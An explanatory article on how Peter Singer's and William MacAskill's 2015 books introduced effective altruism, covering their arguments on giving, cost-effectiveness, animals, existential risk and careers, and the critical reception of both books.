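# Doing Good Better and The Most Good You Can Do: how two books introduced effective altruism to the public in 2015

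## What was effective altruism, and what does Singer's book argue?

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible, and the movement that formed around it. Two books introduced it to general readers in 2015. Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher teaching at Princeton, published *The Most Good You Can Do* with Yale University Press in April. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had helped start the movement, followed in July with *Doing Good Better*.

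In 2006 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked for a hedge fund in Connecticut, asked several charities what a donation would accomplish. Singer recounts in his opening chapters that the charities sent glossy brochures without data, and that one said the information was confidential. The two men left the fund and in 2007 set up GiveWell, the oldest of the movement's organisations, which investigates charities and recommends a few. At Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord calculated how much good he could do by giving away most of a lifetime's academic salary. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to relieve suffering in developing countries. In 2011 MacAskill and five friends founded 80,000 Hours, named for the approximate number of hours in a working life, to advise people on which careers do the most good.

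The two Oxford groups then wanted charitable status under a shared organization. They voted to name it the "Centre for Effective Altruism", over "High Impact Alliance" and "Evidence-based Charity Association", and the movement soon took its name from the Centre. The Centre dates from 2012. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023), a critical study of the movement's rhetoric, dates the movement's formal launch to the same year.

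Effective altruists use "cause" to mean a broad problem that donors or workers might choose to address, such as extreme poverty, factory farming or the risk of human extinction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic reduction in humanity's potential.

### How much to give, and where

Singer's part in this began long before GiveWell. In late 1971, with millions of refugees from East Bengal short of food and shelter, he wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". It appeared in 1972, and philosophy teachers have assigned it ever since. Its argument runs as follows:

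1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving to relief organisations, and the new clothes or new car they would forgo are not of comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong of them not to.

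The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Singer supports with a story. You walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. Obviously you should wade in, even though it will muddy your clothes. He then points out that the principle behind this judgement ignores distance, so a child ten thousand miles away has the same claim to your help as one ten yards away. The number of other people who could help doesn't matter either. You still have to wade in if other passers-by are standing around the pond doing nothing. In its strong form, the principle requires people to keep giving until another gift would hurt them as much as it helped the recipient. Singer admits in the 2015 book that he has never come near that point. He and his wife gave about a tenth of their income in 1972 and about a third by the time he wrote the book.

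The 1972 article is mostly about how much to give. Singer trusted experts at the famine-relief organisations to direct the money well enough. By 2015 he had much more evidence, and where to give had become his main subject. In *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer (2015) reports comparisons by the Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research centre at MIT that runs randomised trials of aid projects. Spending $100 on treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms produced 13.9 extra years of schooling in total. Spending $100 on telling parents about the higher wages that educated workers earn produced 20.7 extra years.

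Singer's most vivid example is from San Francisco, where in 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation let a five-year-old who had been through chemotherapy spend a day as "Batkid" in front of twenty thousand people. The foundation put the average cost of a wish at $7,500. Singer says the story gives him a warm glow too, but that the same sum spent on bednets against malaria would save at least three children's lives.

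Singer is less demanding about how much people should give than he was in 1972. His argument still rests on the idea, stated in the preface, that "we should do the most good we can". But he now distinguishes a fully ethical life, which meets that standard, from a minimally acceptable one, which requires using a substantial part of one's spare resources to do good. He places most effective altruists between the two and sees little point in their feeling guilty about it.

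Parts of the book are based on the Castle Lectures that Singer gave at Yale in 2013, according to the imprint of the German edition, *Effektiver Altruismus*. The contents list published with Singer's *Preface* shows fifteen chapters in four parts, which cover what effective altruism is, how to practise it, motivation and justification, and choosing causes and organisations.

Much of the first half profiles individual people. The book opens with Matt Wage, who took Singer's Practical Ethics class at Princeton in 2009. He calculated that by giving a tenth of an average income to a highly effective charity, he could save about a hundred lives over his career. He compared this to kicking open the door of a burning building and letting a hundred people out. He turned down a postgraduate place at Oxford and joined a Wall Street trading firm, which the movement calls earning to give. A year after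 graduating, he was donating a six-figure sum, roughly half his pay.

In a short note on the book, *Peter Singer's The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Singer describes a few of the others. Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman gave away a third of their income even when they were living on $40,000 a year, and Chris Croy gave a kidney to a stranger. Most of these people use numbers to explain their choices. Zell Kravinsky, who gave away nearly all of a $45 million property fortune, also donated a kidney, because the risk of dying from the operation was 1 in 4,000 and he saw no reason to value his life at 4,000 times a stranger's.

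### The museum wing

Singer's claim about where to give assumes that causes can be compared, which many professionals in philanthropy deny. The Life You Can Save recounts in *Give effectively to make your good deeds better* that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a firm that guides wealthy donors, stated on its website that there was no way to select the most urgent issue. Singer answered the firm in the *New York Times* in August 2013, and again in chapter 11 of *The Most Good You Can Do*, by comparing two gifts of $100,000.

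Singer compares two ways to give $100,000. The first is to help an art museum build a $50 million wing. Dobrzynski (2013), in *Peter Singer Says*, quotes the attendance figures from the newspaper version of the comparison, which assumes a million visitors a year for fifty years. The gift pays for one five-hundredth of the wing, so the donor can claim one five-hundredth of those fifty million visits, or 100,000. The second is to fight trachoma, an infectious eye disease. At $100 a case, the gift spares 1,000 people fifteen years of blindness. The museum gift therefore improves 100 visits for every person the other gift spares from blindness.

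Singer then imagines a demon who hates the new wing and blinds one of every hundred visitors, chosen at random, for fifteen years. Giving What We Can's *Peter Singer's The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) answers "Definitely not!" to the question of whether to go in. Singer wants that answer because anyone who stays out has judged that one case of blindness outweighs a hundred visits, which is the ratio between the two gifts. Because people often reason badly about small chances of disaster, he adds a version without chance. Fifteen years is 5,475 days, and a hundredth of that is 54.75, so anyone who would not accept almost 55 days of blindness in exchange for seeing the wing should prefer the trachoma charity. In the newspaper version, as a passage in *Good Charity, Bad Charity* (2013) shows, Singer thought the visit not worth the risk even if the demon blinded only one visitor in 1,000. He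 therefore concluded that the blindness charity offers "at least 10 times the value" of the museum, a figure reported in Createquity's *Uncomfortable Thoughts* (2013).

The example does show that these two causes can be ranked, which is enough to refute the claim that no ranking is ever possible. The result is also robust to errors in the figures. If preventing a case of blindness really cost ten times as much, a visitor would still have to accept five and a half days without sight in exchange for seeing the wing. At a hundred times the cost, it would be about thirteen hours, and an art lover might begin to hesitate. This margin is needed because the book's cost figures are rough. Singer also reports Ord's estimate that $1.7 million could cure eighty thousand people of blindness, which is about $21 a person, a fifth of the cost in the museum example.

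Dobrzynski objected that the benefits of art museums cannot be fully quantified. Singer's demon thought experiment partly avoids this objection, because each visitor weighs whatever she values about the visit without having to put a number on it. But it leaves out any value the wing has for people who never go inside.

Extending the method to other pairs is harder. Singer considers the view of the Harvard philosopher Thomas Scanlon that no number of small pleasures can justify leaving one person in severe pain. On this view, a television station should interrupt a football match to rescue an injured technician, even if a billion people are watching. Scanlon's view also favours the trachoma charity, but without adding up benefits, so the museum case does not show whether adding them up is the right method. Singer also quotes Melissa Berman, then the head of Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors,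 who asked whether $100,000 does more good preventing blindness, feeding the starving, rescuing abused animals or keeping glaciers frozen. Most of those pairs involve grave harm on both sides, and a reader cannot imagine herself at risk of each harm in turn, as she can with a museum visit and blindness. In his next chapter, "Difficult Comparisons", Singer concedes that healthy people often misjudge what an illness or disability is like, and that people who have adapted to one may have forgotten how much better good health was.

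### Animals

The hardest comparison in the book is between humans and other animals, the subject of Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer leaves open the factual question of whether a chicken suffers as much as a person, and separates it from the ethical question of whether equal suffering matters equally. He thinks it does, and that discounting pain because of the victim's species is wrong in much the same way as the cruder forms of racism.

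Singer is more definite about priorities within the animal cause. American shelters, fur farms and laboratories together kill about 25.5 million animals a year. Singer cites an estimate that 139 million chickens a year die of their conditions before they reach slaughter. Thousands of American organisations look after dogs and cats and relatively few work for farmed animals, so he expects a donation to farmed-animal groups to go much further. He reports that some effective altruists consider such donations the most cost-effective way to reduce suffering. He does not dispute this, but he does not rank their cause above poverty either.

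### Preventing human extinction

In the last chapter (pages 165 to 178), Singer asks whether effective altruists should spend their money on preventing human extinction. He takes his definition of existential risk from Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom defines it as a risk that threatens to annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to curtail its potential for good. Singer points out that this refers to a kind of life, not to a species. The dangers he lists are asteroids, nuclear war, natural pandemics, engineered pandemics, runaway warming, self-replicating nanotechnology (which he hopes stays in science fiction), an accident in a particle collider, and a superintelligent AI that is beyond human control and perhaps hostile enough to eliminate us.

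Singer also considers the cost of saving lives through asteroid defence. Merten, in a 2016 review titled *The Most Good You Can Do*, gives the main figures with their page numbers. Singer cites NASA for the estimate that a large asteroid or comet hits the Earth once in 100,000 years or less often, and suggests that asteroid defence might save lives for a "relatively modest" $1 million each. That is well below the $6 million to $9.1 million at which American agencies value a life when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost. But it is 400 times the lowest figure the book gives for a bednet charity, which saves a child for as little as $2,500.

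If only the people alive today count, fighting malaria is clearly a better use of money than reducing the risk of extinction, so the argument for extinction work has to rest on people who do not exist yet. Singer draws on Derek Parfit for that argument. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war also prevents every later generation from existing. Bostrom reasons in the same way, assuming that lives which will exist only if we avoid extinction count as much as any others. There could be an enormous number of these lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than almost anything else a donor could fund.

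Singer questions that assumption. He offers an alternative he calls the prior existence view, under which we should make life as good as possible for everyone who will exist regardless of what we do, but have no obligation to bring more people into existence. He notes that this fits the common belief that nobody has a duty to have children. On this view extinction would still be terrible for its victims, but the comparison returns to roughly $1 million against $2,500.

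Two years earlier he had co-written a firmer answer with Beckstead and Wage, the trader whose bednet calculation opens the book. In *Preventing human extinction*, Beckstead, Singer and Wage (2013) argued that the deaths of billions would be "by far, not the worst thing" about extinction; the worst would be the absence of future generations. If the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago had wiped out our ancestors, they say, the suffering of those who died would look trivial beside the loss of the 100 billion or so lives since. They also argue directly against the prior existence view. Creating a child who will have a short and miserable life is bad for that child. If creating a happy child could never be good for the child, then having children would always risk harm with no compensating benefit, and it would seem wrong to have any.

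It is hard to tell whether Singer changed his mind between the essay and the book, or whether the joint essay went further than he would have gone alone. *The Point of View of the Universe*, published in the year between, suggests a middle position. In it, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) advise readers who find the prior existence view more plausible to allow for being mistaken and give a possible future life some weight, say a tenth of the weight of an existing one. If the future holds only as many lives as the period since Toba, 100 billion, they would still count as much as ten billion existing lives, more than everyone alive in 2015. De Lazari-Radek and Singer attach one condition, that we have "some understanding of what will reduce that risk".

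In 2015 Singer thought asteroids met that condition better than anything else on his list. When Dylan Matthews of Vox asked him that year which existential risk concerned him most, he chose asteroids because he could see what to do about them. NASA was already finding out which ones were on a collision course, and the next step was to work out how to deflect them. He could suggest only better security against bioterrorism, and he said it was very hard to see, at that stage, what anyone could do to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Beckstead and colleagues had also begun with asteroids, putting the odds of an extinction-sized impact this century at about one in a million. They mentioned "dangerous future technologies" but did not name AI.

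Singer discusses AI on page 176 of *The Most Good You Can Do*. He writes that the evolution of superior human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees but good for humans, and may prove good overall. Applying the same reasoning to machines, he argues that if they killed every living human, that would be only a small part of the loss Parfit and Bostrom have in mind, because other conscious, intelligent beings would carry on. He therefore thinks that whether advanced AI is friendly to us matters less than whether it favors promoting the wellbeing of all sentient beings, including itself.

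This follows from Bostrom's definition only if the machines are conscious. If they are not, killing us would destroy everything the definition was meant to protect. Singer also suggests that superintelligent beings might do the most good they can "even without any special effort on our part", because beings who reason well are better able to take an impartial view. He makes this conditional on an argument in his eighth chapter, where all the evidence is about people. Kravinsky and Ord describe their giving as a matter of arithmetic. The economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood found that when a charity's letters included scientific evidence of its effectiveness, more of its large donors gave and fewer of its small ones did. But Singer says effective altruists use reason to redirect feelings they already have, which gives little basis for predicting what a machine without such feelings would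 do.

Singer does not want the movement to lead with existential risk. Earlier in the chapter he argues that helping the global poor is more likely to draw people into effective altruism, and that as more people join, more will eventually come to care about extinction and pay to prevent it. On pages 177 and 178, straight after the passage on AI, he recommends measures that do good now and may also reduce the risk of extinction. Eating fewer animal products would spare animals, cut greenhouse gas emissions and leave fewer crowded farms where new viruses could evolve. Educating women and giving them more say in world affairs might make nuclear war less likely. None of these measures addresses the risk from AI, and a donor could support them all without thinking about extinction.

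## How does MacAskill's book tell readers to compare ways of doing good?

*Doing Good Better* is arranged as a manual. The opening chapter describes how rich the book's readers are by world standards. The next five chapters each explain a question to ask of any good deed, and four more apply the questions to charities, shopping, careers and causes.

*Doing Good Better* (MacAskill, 2015) begins with the failure of the PlayPump, a playground roundabout that pumped water from underground as it turned. Trevor Field, a South African who worked in advertising, bought the patent and won a World Bank award in 2000. Laura Bush, then First Lady, awarded the project $16.4 million, and by 2009 Field's charity had installed 1,800 pumps in southern Africa. Then investigators asked villagers about them. An ordinary roundabout spins freely once it gets going, but a PlayPump needs constant force, so children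 tired quickly and women often ended up pushing it themselves. Competing hand pumps delivered five times as much water an hour at a quarter of the price, making them about twenty times better value.

MacAskill relied on two reports critical of the PlayPump, one of which carried UNICEF's logo. In *Errata for Doing Good Better*, he explains that UNICEF later said it had issued the report by mistake, without first showing a draft to the people concerned. He stands by his assessment of the pump.

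He thinks charities get away with such failures because donors receive so little feedback. Someone who buys a polyester shirt sold as silk soon finds out, but a donor to a bad charity may never hear that it failed. His remedy is to ask five questions before giving money or time:

1. How many people will this help, and how much will it help each of them?
2. Could the same money or time do more good elsewhere?
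3. Are other people neglecting the problem?
4. What would happen without you?
5. How likely is success, and how much good would it do?

### Measuring a benefit

MacAskill compares different kinds of benefit using the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in worse health that counts as equal. On the scale he uses, a year with untreated AIDS counts as 0.5, a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs as 0.9, and a year of blindness as 0.4.

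The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her review for the *London Review of Books*, works through his comparison of two patients. For a 40-year-old with AIDS, the drugs improve the next five years by 0.4 each and then add five more years worth 0.9 each:

(0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 QALYs

Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 improves fifty years by 0.6 each:

0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs

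If the two treatments cost the same, curing the blindness is the better choice. The weights are debatable, because they come from patients' own ratings. Srinivasan points out that dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39. Singer conceded this difficulty in judging illness, but it doesn't change the result here, because a year of blindness would have to count for more than 0.87 before the AIDS drugs were the better choice.

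MacAskill next tells readers to consider costs. Alexey Guzey's hostile and much disputed critique, *William MacAskill misrepresents the evidence underlying his key arguments*, quotes the relevant passages at length. MacAskill estimates that bednets against malaria provide a QALY for about $100. American public health experts consider $50,000 per QALY good value, so the same money can do 500 times as much in a poor country. He finds the same ratio between bednets and treatment for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that affects many people with HIV.

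Because of these gaps, MacAskill asks whether an option is the best available, while most donors ask only whether it does some good. Rubenstein (2016) repeats another of his examples in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*. With $50,000, a donor can pay to train one guide dog for a blind American or for surgery to prevent blindness from trachoma in five hundred people.

### The 100x multiplier

The marginal value of money or work is the good done by one more unit of it, which can differ greatly from the average. Srinivasan illustrates this with coffee, which may matter a lot to you, but after three cups you won't care much about a fourth. MacAskill argues that the average doctor in a rich country helps save many lives, but an additional one saves few, because the existing doctors already do most of the life-saving work. He estimates that a doctor in a very poor country adds about a hundred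 times as much as one in Britain.

MacAskill also asks how neglected a problem is, because the first people to work on it can take the best opportunities. He therefore argues against giving to well-publicised disasters and in favour of fighting malaria, which he says causes 3.3 per cent of the world's lost QALYs and receives only $1.6 billion a year. His errata give newer figures of 1.8 per cent for 2017 and $2.7 billion for 2018. On those numbers, malaria is much less neglected than the book suggested, with about three times as much spending relative to the harm.

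The book's best-known figure, the 100x Multiplier, applies marginal thinking to the reader's own income. It is based on a graph by the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, which plots people's satisfaction with their lives against their income. Each doubling of income goes with the same rise in satisfaction, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $80,000 to $160,000, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. A typical American worker earning $28,000 would need another $28,000 to gain as much as an extremely poor Indian farmer gains from $220. The ratio is 127, which MacAskill rounds down to 100. He compares it to being able to buy yourself a beer for five dollars or someone else a beer for five cents.

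Guzey objects that the graph shows only a correlation, and that MacAskill himself warns elsewhere in the book against inferring causation from correlation. This is a fair criticism of how he presents the graph, but it has limited effect on the multiplier, because the multiplier is a ratio. If income causes only half of the difference in satisfaction, and this is equally true of rich and poor, both sides of the comparison shrink by half and the ratio stays the same. A bigger assumption is that the farmer receives the full value of each dollar the donor gives up, which MacAskill describes as a deliberate simplification.

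### Charities and shopping

MacAskill argues that low administrative spending doesn't make a charity effective, though many donors judge charities by it. He imagines a charity that gives doughnuts to hungry police officers. It spends only 0.1 percent of its money on overheads and pays its chief executive nothing, but donating to it would still be a waste of money. MacAskill uses the example to criticize the rating site Charity Navigator, but Guzey shows that he left out the next sentence of its advice, where the site says that larger charities need a strong infrastructure and that claims of zero overheads are implausible. The example still shows why donors shouldn't judge a charity by its overheads alone.

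The shopping chapter defends buying goods made in sweatshops and questions several ethical habits. Srinivasan summarises some of its findings:

- Most of the extra money people pay for Fairtrade goods goes to middlemen. Most Fairtrade coffee comes from Mexico and Costa Rica, which are much richer than Ethiopia.
- Transport accounts for about 10 per cent of food's carbon footprint and production for 80 per cent, so tomatoes from a heated British greenhouse can have five times the footprint of tomatoes shipped from Spain.
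- A phone charger left plugged in for a year adds less to a person's footprint than one hot bath.

### The doctor and the financier

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened anyway. MacAskill illustrates it with the eradication of smallpox. D. A. Henderson, who took over the World Health Organization's campaign in 1966, won more than a dozen major awards for it. MacAskill gives more credit to Viktor Zhdanov, the Ukrainian who argued for starting the campaign, because someone else would have led it if Henderson hadn't.

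The same reasoning leads to his most controversial career advice. Suppose a doctor working in a poor country would save 300 lives over forty years. If she turned the job down, someone else would probably take it and save most of those lives. If her replacement would save 80 per cent of them, her counterfactual impact is 60 lives. Now suppose she goes into finance instead and gives $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. MacAskill estimates that $3,400 buys about 560 nets and prevents one death on average. Over forty years she would give $2 million, enough to save about 580 people. Few bankers give away that much, so most of those people would have died without her donations.

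Doing Good Better makes the case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. Matt Wage takes this path in Singer's book. MacAskill's example is Greg, a doctor who considered specialising in cancer medicine. On a salary of $200,000, he could give away half and still live very comfortably, and his donations would save dozens of lives a year. Greg gave £20,000 in 2014.

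One worry is that some lucrative jobs do harm. MacAskill used to answer that if you turned down a banking job, someone else would take it and do the same damage. According to Srinivasan, he and 80,000 Hours had backed away from this argument by 2015, partly because there are good economic reasons to think a new recruit increases the total number of bankers. He stopped recommending finance jobs that he thought did direct harm, such as those that create risks taxpayers would have to cover.

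The correction affects doctors too. If a new doctor adds to the total number of doctors, she deserves credit for more of the 300 lives. In the extreme case, where she replaces nobody, the finance career still saves more lives, 580 to 300, but this depends on the cost of saving a life. The two careers would be equal at about $6,700 per life. GiveWell's figure for bednets had risen to about $5,500 by 2024, partly because of inflation. At that price the same $2 million saves about 360 people, which is still more than a doctor who replaces nobody would save, but by a much smaller margin.

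By the time the book came out, 80,000 Hours had become more cautious about earning to give and was encouraging it less strongly than the book did. Rubenstein notes that MacAskill calls earning to give a "solid bet" in the book. But on 6 July 2015, three weeks before the American edition was published, MacAskill posted a statement on the 80,000 Hours website that only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term.

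### Long shots and measured results

To deal with uncertainty, MacAskill uses expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Giving What We Can's *Doing Good Better* (2015), a review on the organisation's blog, gives the example of a coin toss that pays $2 for heads and costs $1 for tails. Its expected value is (0.5 × $2) − (0.5 × $1), or 50 cents. An unlikely success can therefore have a higher expected value than a certain one if it is large enough. MacAskill advised an Oxford student who was thinking of going into politics, and estimated from past records that someone like her had a one in thirty chance of entering Parliament. He still thought the attempt worthwhile and put its expected value at £8 million, which implies that winning a seat would be worth about £240 million.

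The charities MacAskill recommends mostly provide health care or cash in poor countries, although this part of the method would seem to favour ambitious, uncertain projects. This is partly because the benefits there are large and cheap. A bednet costs about six dollars, and the 100x Multiplier applies to any money that reaches the very poor. The results are also unusually easy to measure. Researchers can give nets to some villages and not others, count the deaths and convert them into QALYs. Rubenstein, citing the book's own discussion, argues that this biases the movement's charity evaluators towards health programmes and cash transfers, and away from political advocacy.

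MacAskill wants evidence from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers decide by lot who receives a programme and compare them with those who don't, to see what would have happened without it. In Devpolicy's *Brother, can you spare an RCT* (2016), the aid researcher Terence Wood agrees that aid workers should run more of these trials, but says that no trial can test Oxfam's work on global inequality or climate change. MacAskill calls big charities like Oxfam "very difficult to evaluate" and doubts they would match his recommended charities even if someone could evaluate them. Wood thinks this judgement is far too confident. Campaigns to improve government aid, for instance, might do a great deal of good because governments give much more than private donors.

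Wood also notices that MacAskill relaxes his standards elsewhere. He recommends the charity Cool Earth for offsetting carbon emissions on the basis of its own website and some rough arithmetic. Wood accepts rough arithmetic but wishes MacAskill had allowed it for aid as well. The criticism is persuasive, because the calculation for the Oxford student is not based on a trial either. None of the five questions requires a trial. MacAskill's preference for measured results is a further judgement about how far to trust estimates made without them, so a reader could accept his method and still give to Oxfam.

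### The deworming dispute

The book's model of good evidence comes from Kenya, where the economist Michael Kremer tested ways of improving schools. Extra textbooks raised test scores only for the best pupils, and neither flip charts nor smaller classes had a noticeable effect. Kremer then tried treating children for intestinal worms, which MacAskill writes "worked *incredibly* well". Absenteeism fell by a quarter, and each $100 bought ten additional years of school attendance in total. Ten years later, the treated children were working 3.4 more hours a week and earning 20 per cent more than the others.

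Guzey found a flaw in this comparison. MacAskill judges textbooks by test scores but deworming by attendance. Kremer and Edward Miguel had already reported in 2004 that they found no evidence that deworming improved test scores. MacAskill leaves out this result, which would have made the two programs look equal on that measure. Attendance may be valuable in itself, but a reader of the introduction would assume that the dewormed children learned more.

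In 2015 other researchers published a re-analysis of the trial and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *The Worm Wars*, an episode of the podcast Maintenance Phase, lists both and describes the dispute that followed among experts on research methods. In an online reply to Guzey, MacAskill said that as he learned more about the evidence he had "become less happy" with how he presented it. In his errata, he concedes that the size of the benefits is uncertain and that the evidence is better for later earnings than for attendance.

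Even the evidence on earnings is imprecise. Guzey quotes a 2016 paper by Kremer, Miguel and two colleagues, in which treated people earned 15 per cent more outside farming, but the difference was not statistically significant. MacAskill now defends deworming mainly because it is so cheap. He argues that someone with a dozen worms in their stomach would pay fifty cents for a pill that offered a good chance of higher earnings later. This is a reasonable argument from expected value, but the introduction had presented deworming as a proven success.

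The estimates for bednets are firmer, though GiveWell warned on the page MacAskill cites that readers should not take them literally. Guzey accuses MacAskill of doing so, but GiveWell told Guzey it was happy with how MacAskill used its figures, and the book does warn that they are only estimates. MacAskill argues that if the best programme looks 500 times better than the worst, it would still be ten times better after a fifty-fold error. This argument works for comparing bednets with treatment for Kaposi's sarcoma. It gives much less support to precise rankings among the top charities, since in 2014 GiveWell's most optimistic and most pessimistic figures for one deworming charity differed by a factor of more than 2,000.

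### Choosing a cause

The last numbered chapter compares whole causes, where trials are seldom possible. Giving What We Can's review lists these causes as extreme poverty, criminal justice reform in the United States, international labour mobility, factory farming, climate change and global catastrophic risks. MacAskill compares them by scale (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how much it needs more resources) and tractability (how much progress those resources could achieve). The reviewer reads the chapter as describing a debate among effective altruists, and disagrees with MacAskill about how tractable criminal justice reform is.

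Although most of the book's examples concern poverty, MacAskill does not claim to have shown that fighting it is the best cause. In an endnote he calls the figure of one hundred in his 100x Multiplier "a baseline", because he reached it by looking only at global poverty. He says the causes in chapter ten may offer better opportunities, in which case the figure is too low.

MacAskill's case on factory farming depends on how bad the animals' lives are. In the chapter on shopping he recommends giving up eggs before beef, because caged hens suffer more than cattle and the average American consumes 0.8 of a laying hen a year but only a tenth of a cow. He cites welfare scores from the agricultural economist Bailey Norwood, which he reports as 6 for beef cattle, −5 for caged hens and −1 for chickens raised for meat. According to the errata, the score for cattle is correct but the other two are mistaken.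 MacAskill says this doesn't affect his conclusion about eggs. It matters more for chicken meat, because Norwood's actual score for chickens raised for meat was 3, meaning that their lives are worth living. MacAskill still advises readers to stop eating chicken, because he says other evidence suggests the birds' lives are not worth living. He may be right, but the comparison depends heavily on which expert one believes. For donors, he cites an estimate that $100 spent on leaflets persuades one person to give up meat for a year.

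MacAskill starts from the usual economic estimates of the harm from climate change. *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA*, a post on the movement's online forum that quotes the passage, gives his figures as a loss of about 2 per cent of world output from warming of 2 to 4°C, roughly one year's growth. At $32 a tonne, the average American's emissions do about $670 of damage a year. MacAskill estimates that the same person could offset them through Cool Earth for $105, so offsetting looks worthwhile even on these mild estimates.

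MacAskill then argues that readers should also consider outcomes worse than the mild forecast. He reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives more than a 5 per cent probability to warming above 6°C and allows a small chance of 10°C or more, which could cause civilisation to collapse. Expected value has to include these outcomes, so the true cost of a tonne of carbon could be much higher than $32. The forum post complains that his later table of causes goes back to the milder scenario, and that readers will conclude climate change is not worth much worry. But MacAskill also presents research on geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, as a neglected response to the extreme case. This research received about $11 million a year, while the American government spent about $8 billion a year on climate change overall.

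The argument about extreme warming multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss, and it applies equally to other global catastrophes. Giving What We Can's review lists these catastrophes as a single item, without mentioning AI. Srinivasan's review does discuss AI, as its title suggests, but her material comes from a journalist's report of an effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters that summer.

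## How were the two books received?

Reviewers who liked the books mostly liked the demand that charities show results. Nicholas Kristof (2015), in *The Trader Who Donates Half His Pay*, devoted his *New York Times* column to Singer's book the week it came out. He called Matt Wage "the only finance guy who I wish could be paid more" and judged Singer's argument basically right. But he was unsure where a giver should stop, thought loyalty mattered too, and was uncomfortable with choosing a job only for its pay.

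The economist Alex Tabarrok welcomed MacAskill's book on the blog Marginal Revolution. He was struck by a thought experiment in which a woman stops you in the street and asks you to invest in a cosmetics company because it spends more than 90 per cent of its money on making its products. MacAskill says nobody would invest on that basis, but Tabarrok pointed out that some people do when high-pressure salesmen sell them dubious shares. He concluded that charities raise money with methods that are disreputable everywhere else. He wanted donors to take pride in how they give as well as how much.

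In his *Atlantic* article *The Greatest Good*, Derek Thompson (2015) describes how MacAskill won him over in person while staying in the New York apartment Thompson shared with friends. Thompson's mother had died of cancer and his father had narrowly survived it. He wanted to give away a meaningful sum, and he asked philosophers and poverty experts where it should go. Iason Gabriel, a politics lecturer at Oxford, made what Thompson thought a surprisingly strong case for tax reform in poor countries, since Africa loses more through illicit flows of money than it receives in government aid. But Thompson wanted to prevent early deaths with a high degree of certainty, which ruled out tax reform before he had compared how much good it might do. Several experts told him that, given this aim, he should go to GiveWell.

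### Politics and the causes of poverty

Srinivasan complained in the *London Review of Books* that MacAskill never asks why poor people are poor. She noted that the word "oppression" appears once in his book, and that he doesn't address debt, war, imperialism or the exploitation of labour as sources of misery. He compares giving to "a 99 per cent off sale", and she found it ironic that he discussed global inequality in the language of global capitalism. She suspected that a movement that takes existing institutions as given appeals to people who have done well out of them. In 2022, a critic of MacAskill's later work still recommended her "high profile, prescient critique" in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*.

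Yet Srinivasan conceded that nothing in principle ties effective altruism to conventional means, and that effective altruists should support an anti-capitalist revolution if it would do the most good. A person could even earn to give for radical causes, as Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx. She also noticed that some members of the movement had taken up systemic change, meaning change to political and economic institutions rather than aid given within them. But she still doubted that calculations would help much with such change, because it is very hard to estimate the probability and value of an unrecognisably different society, and people can see that American prisons need fixing without a model. She therefore expected the movement to have less to add the further it went into politics.

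MacAskill answered with a letter to the editor, which he lists with the review under *Media Coverage*. Other effective altruists replied that they had considered causes such as trade and debt but doubted that extra work on them would achieve much, or weren't sure what a better system would look like. MacAskill's book is also broader than Srinivasan suggests. The causes compared in its last numbered chapter include criminal justice reform and international labour mobility, both of which would require new laws. Common sense is not much help to a donor choosing between prisons, migration and malaria, even if it is obvious that prisons need fixing.

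Singer had faced similar objections nearly three months earlier, when the *Boston Review* published his essay on effective altruism alongside responses to it. HistPhil's *From the Editors* (2015) lists eleven respondents, including Gabriel, Rubenstein and the economists Angus Deaton and Daron Acemoglu.

Deaton, who taught at Princeton with Singer and won the Nobel prize in economics that October, denied that donors can save lives at a known price. He argued that randomised trials measure a programme's immediate effects but miss its wider consequences. He blamed poverty on politics and thought that aid often makes the politics worse, because a ruler who relies on foreign money has less need to please his own people. *Angus Deaton and Rwanda’s Health Minister, Agnes Binagwaho, square off* (Opalo, 2015) quotes his example, in which he accuses Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, of "farming" children,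 meaning that Kagame keeps more of them alive in exchange for foreign support for his undemocratic rule.

Binagwaho, the health minister, replied in *Angus Deaton's Cartoonish Moral Calculus* (2015) that all Rwandans had access to health insurance and that maternal deaths had fallen at an unprecedented rate. Her reply shows how much Rwandans might lose if donors withdrew, but not whether aid helps to keep Kagame in office. Deaton worries mainly about large flows of government aid, though. Rubenstein reports that GiveWell had directed about $172 million to its recommended charities in its first nine years, which seems too little to keep a dictator in power.

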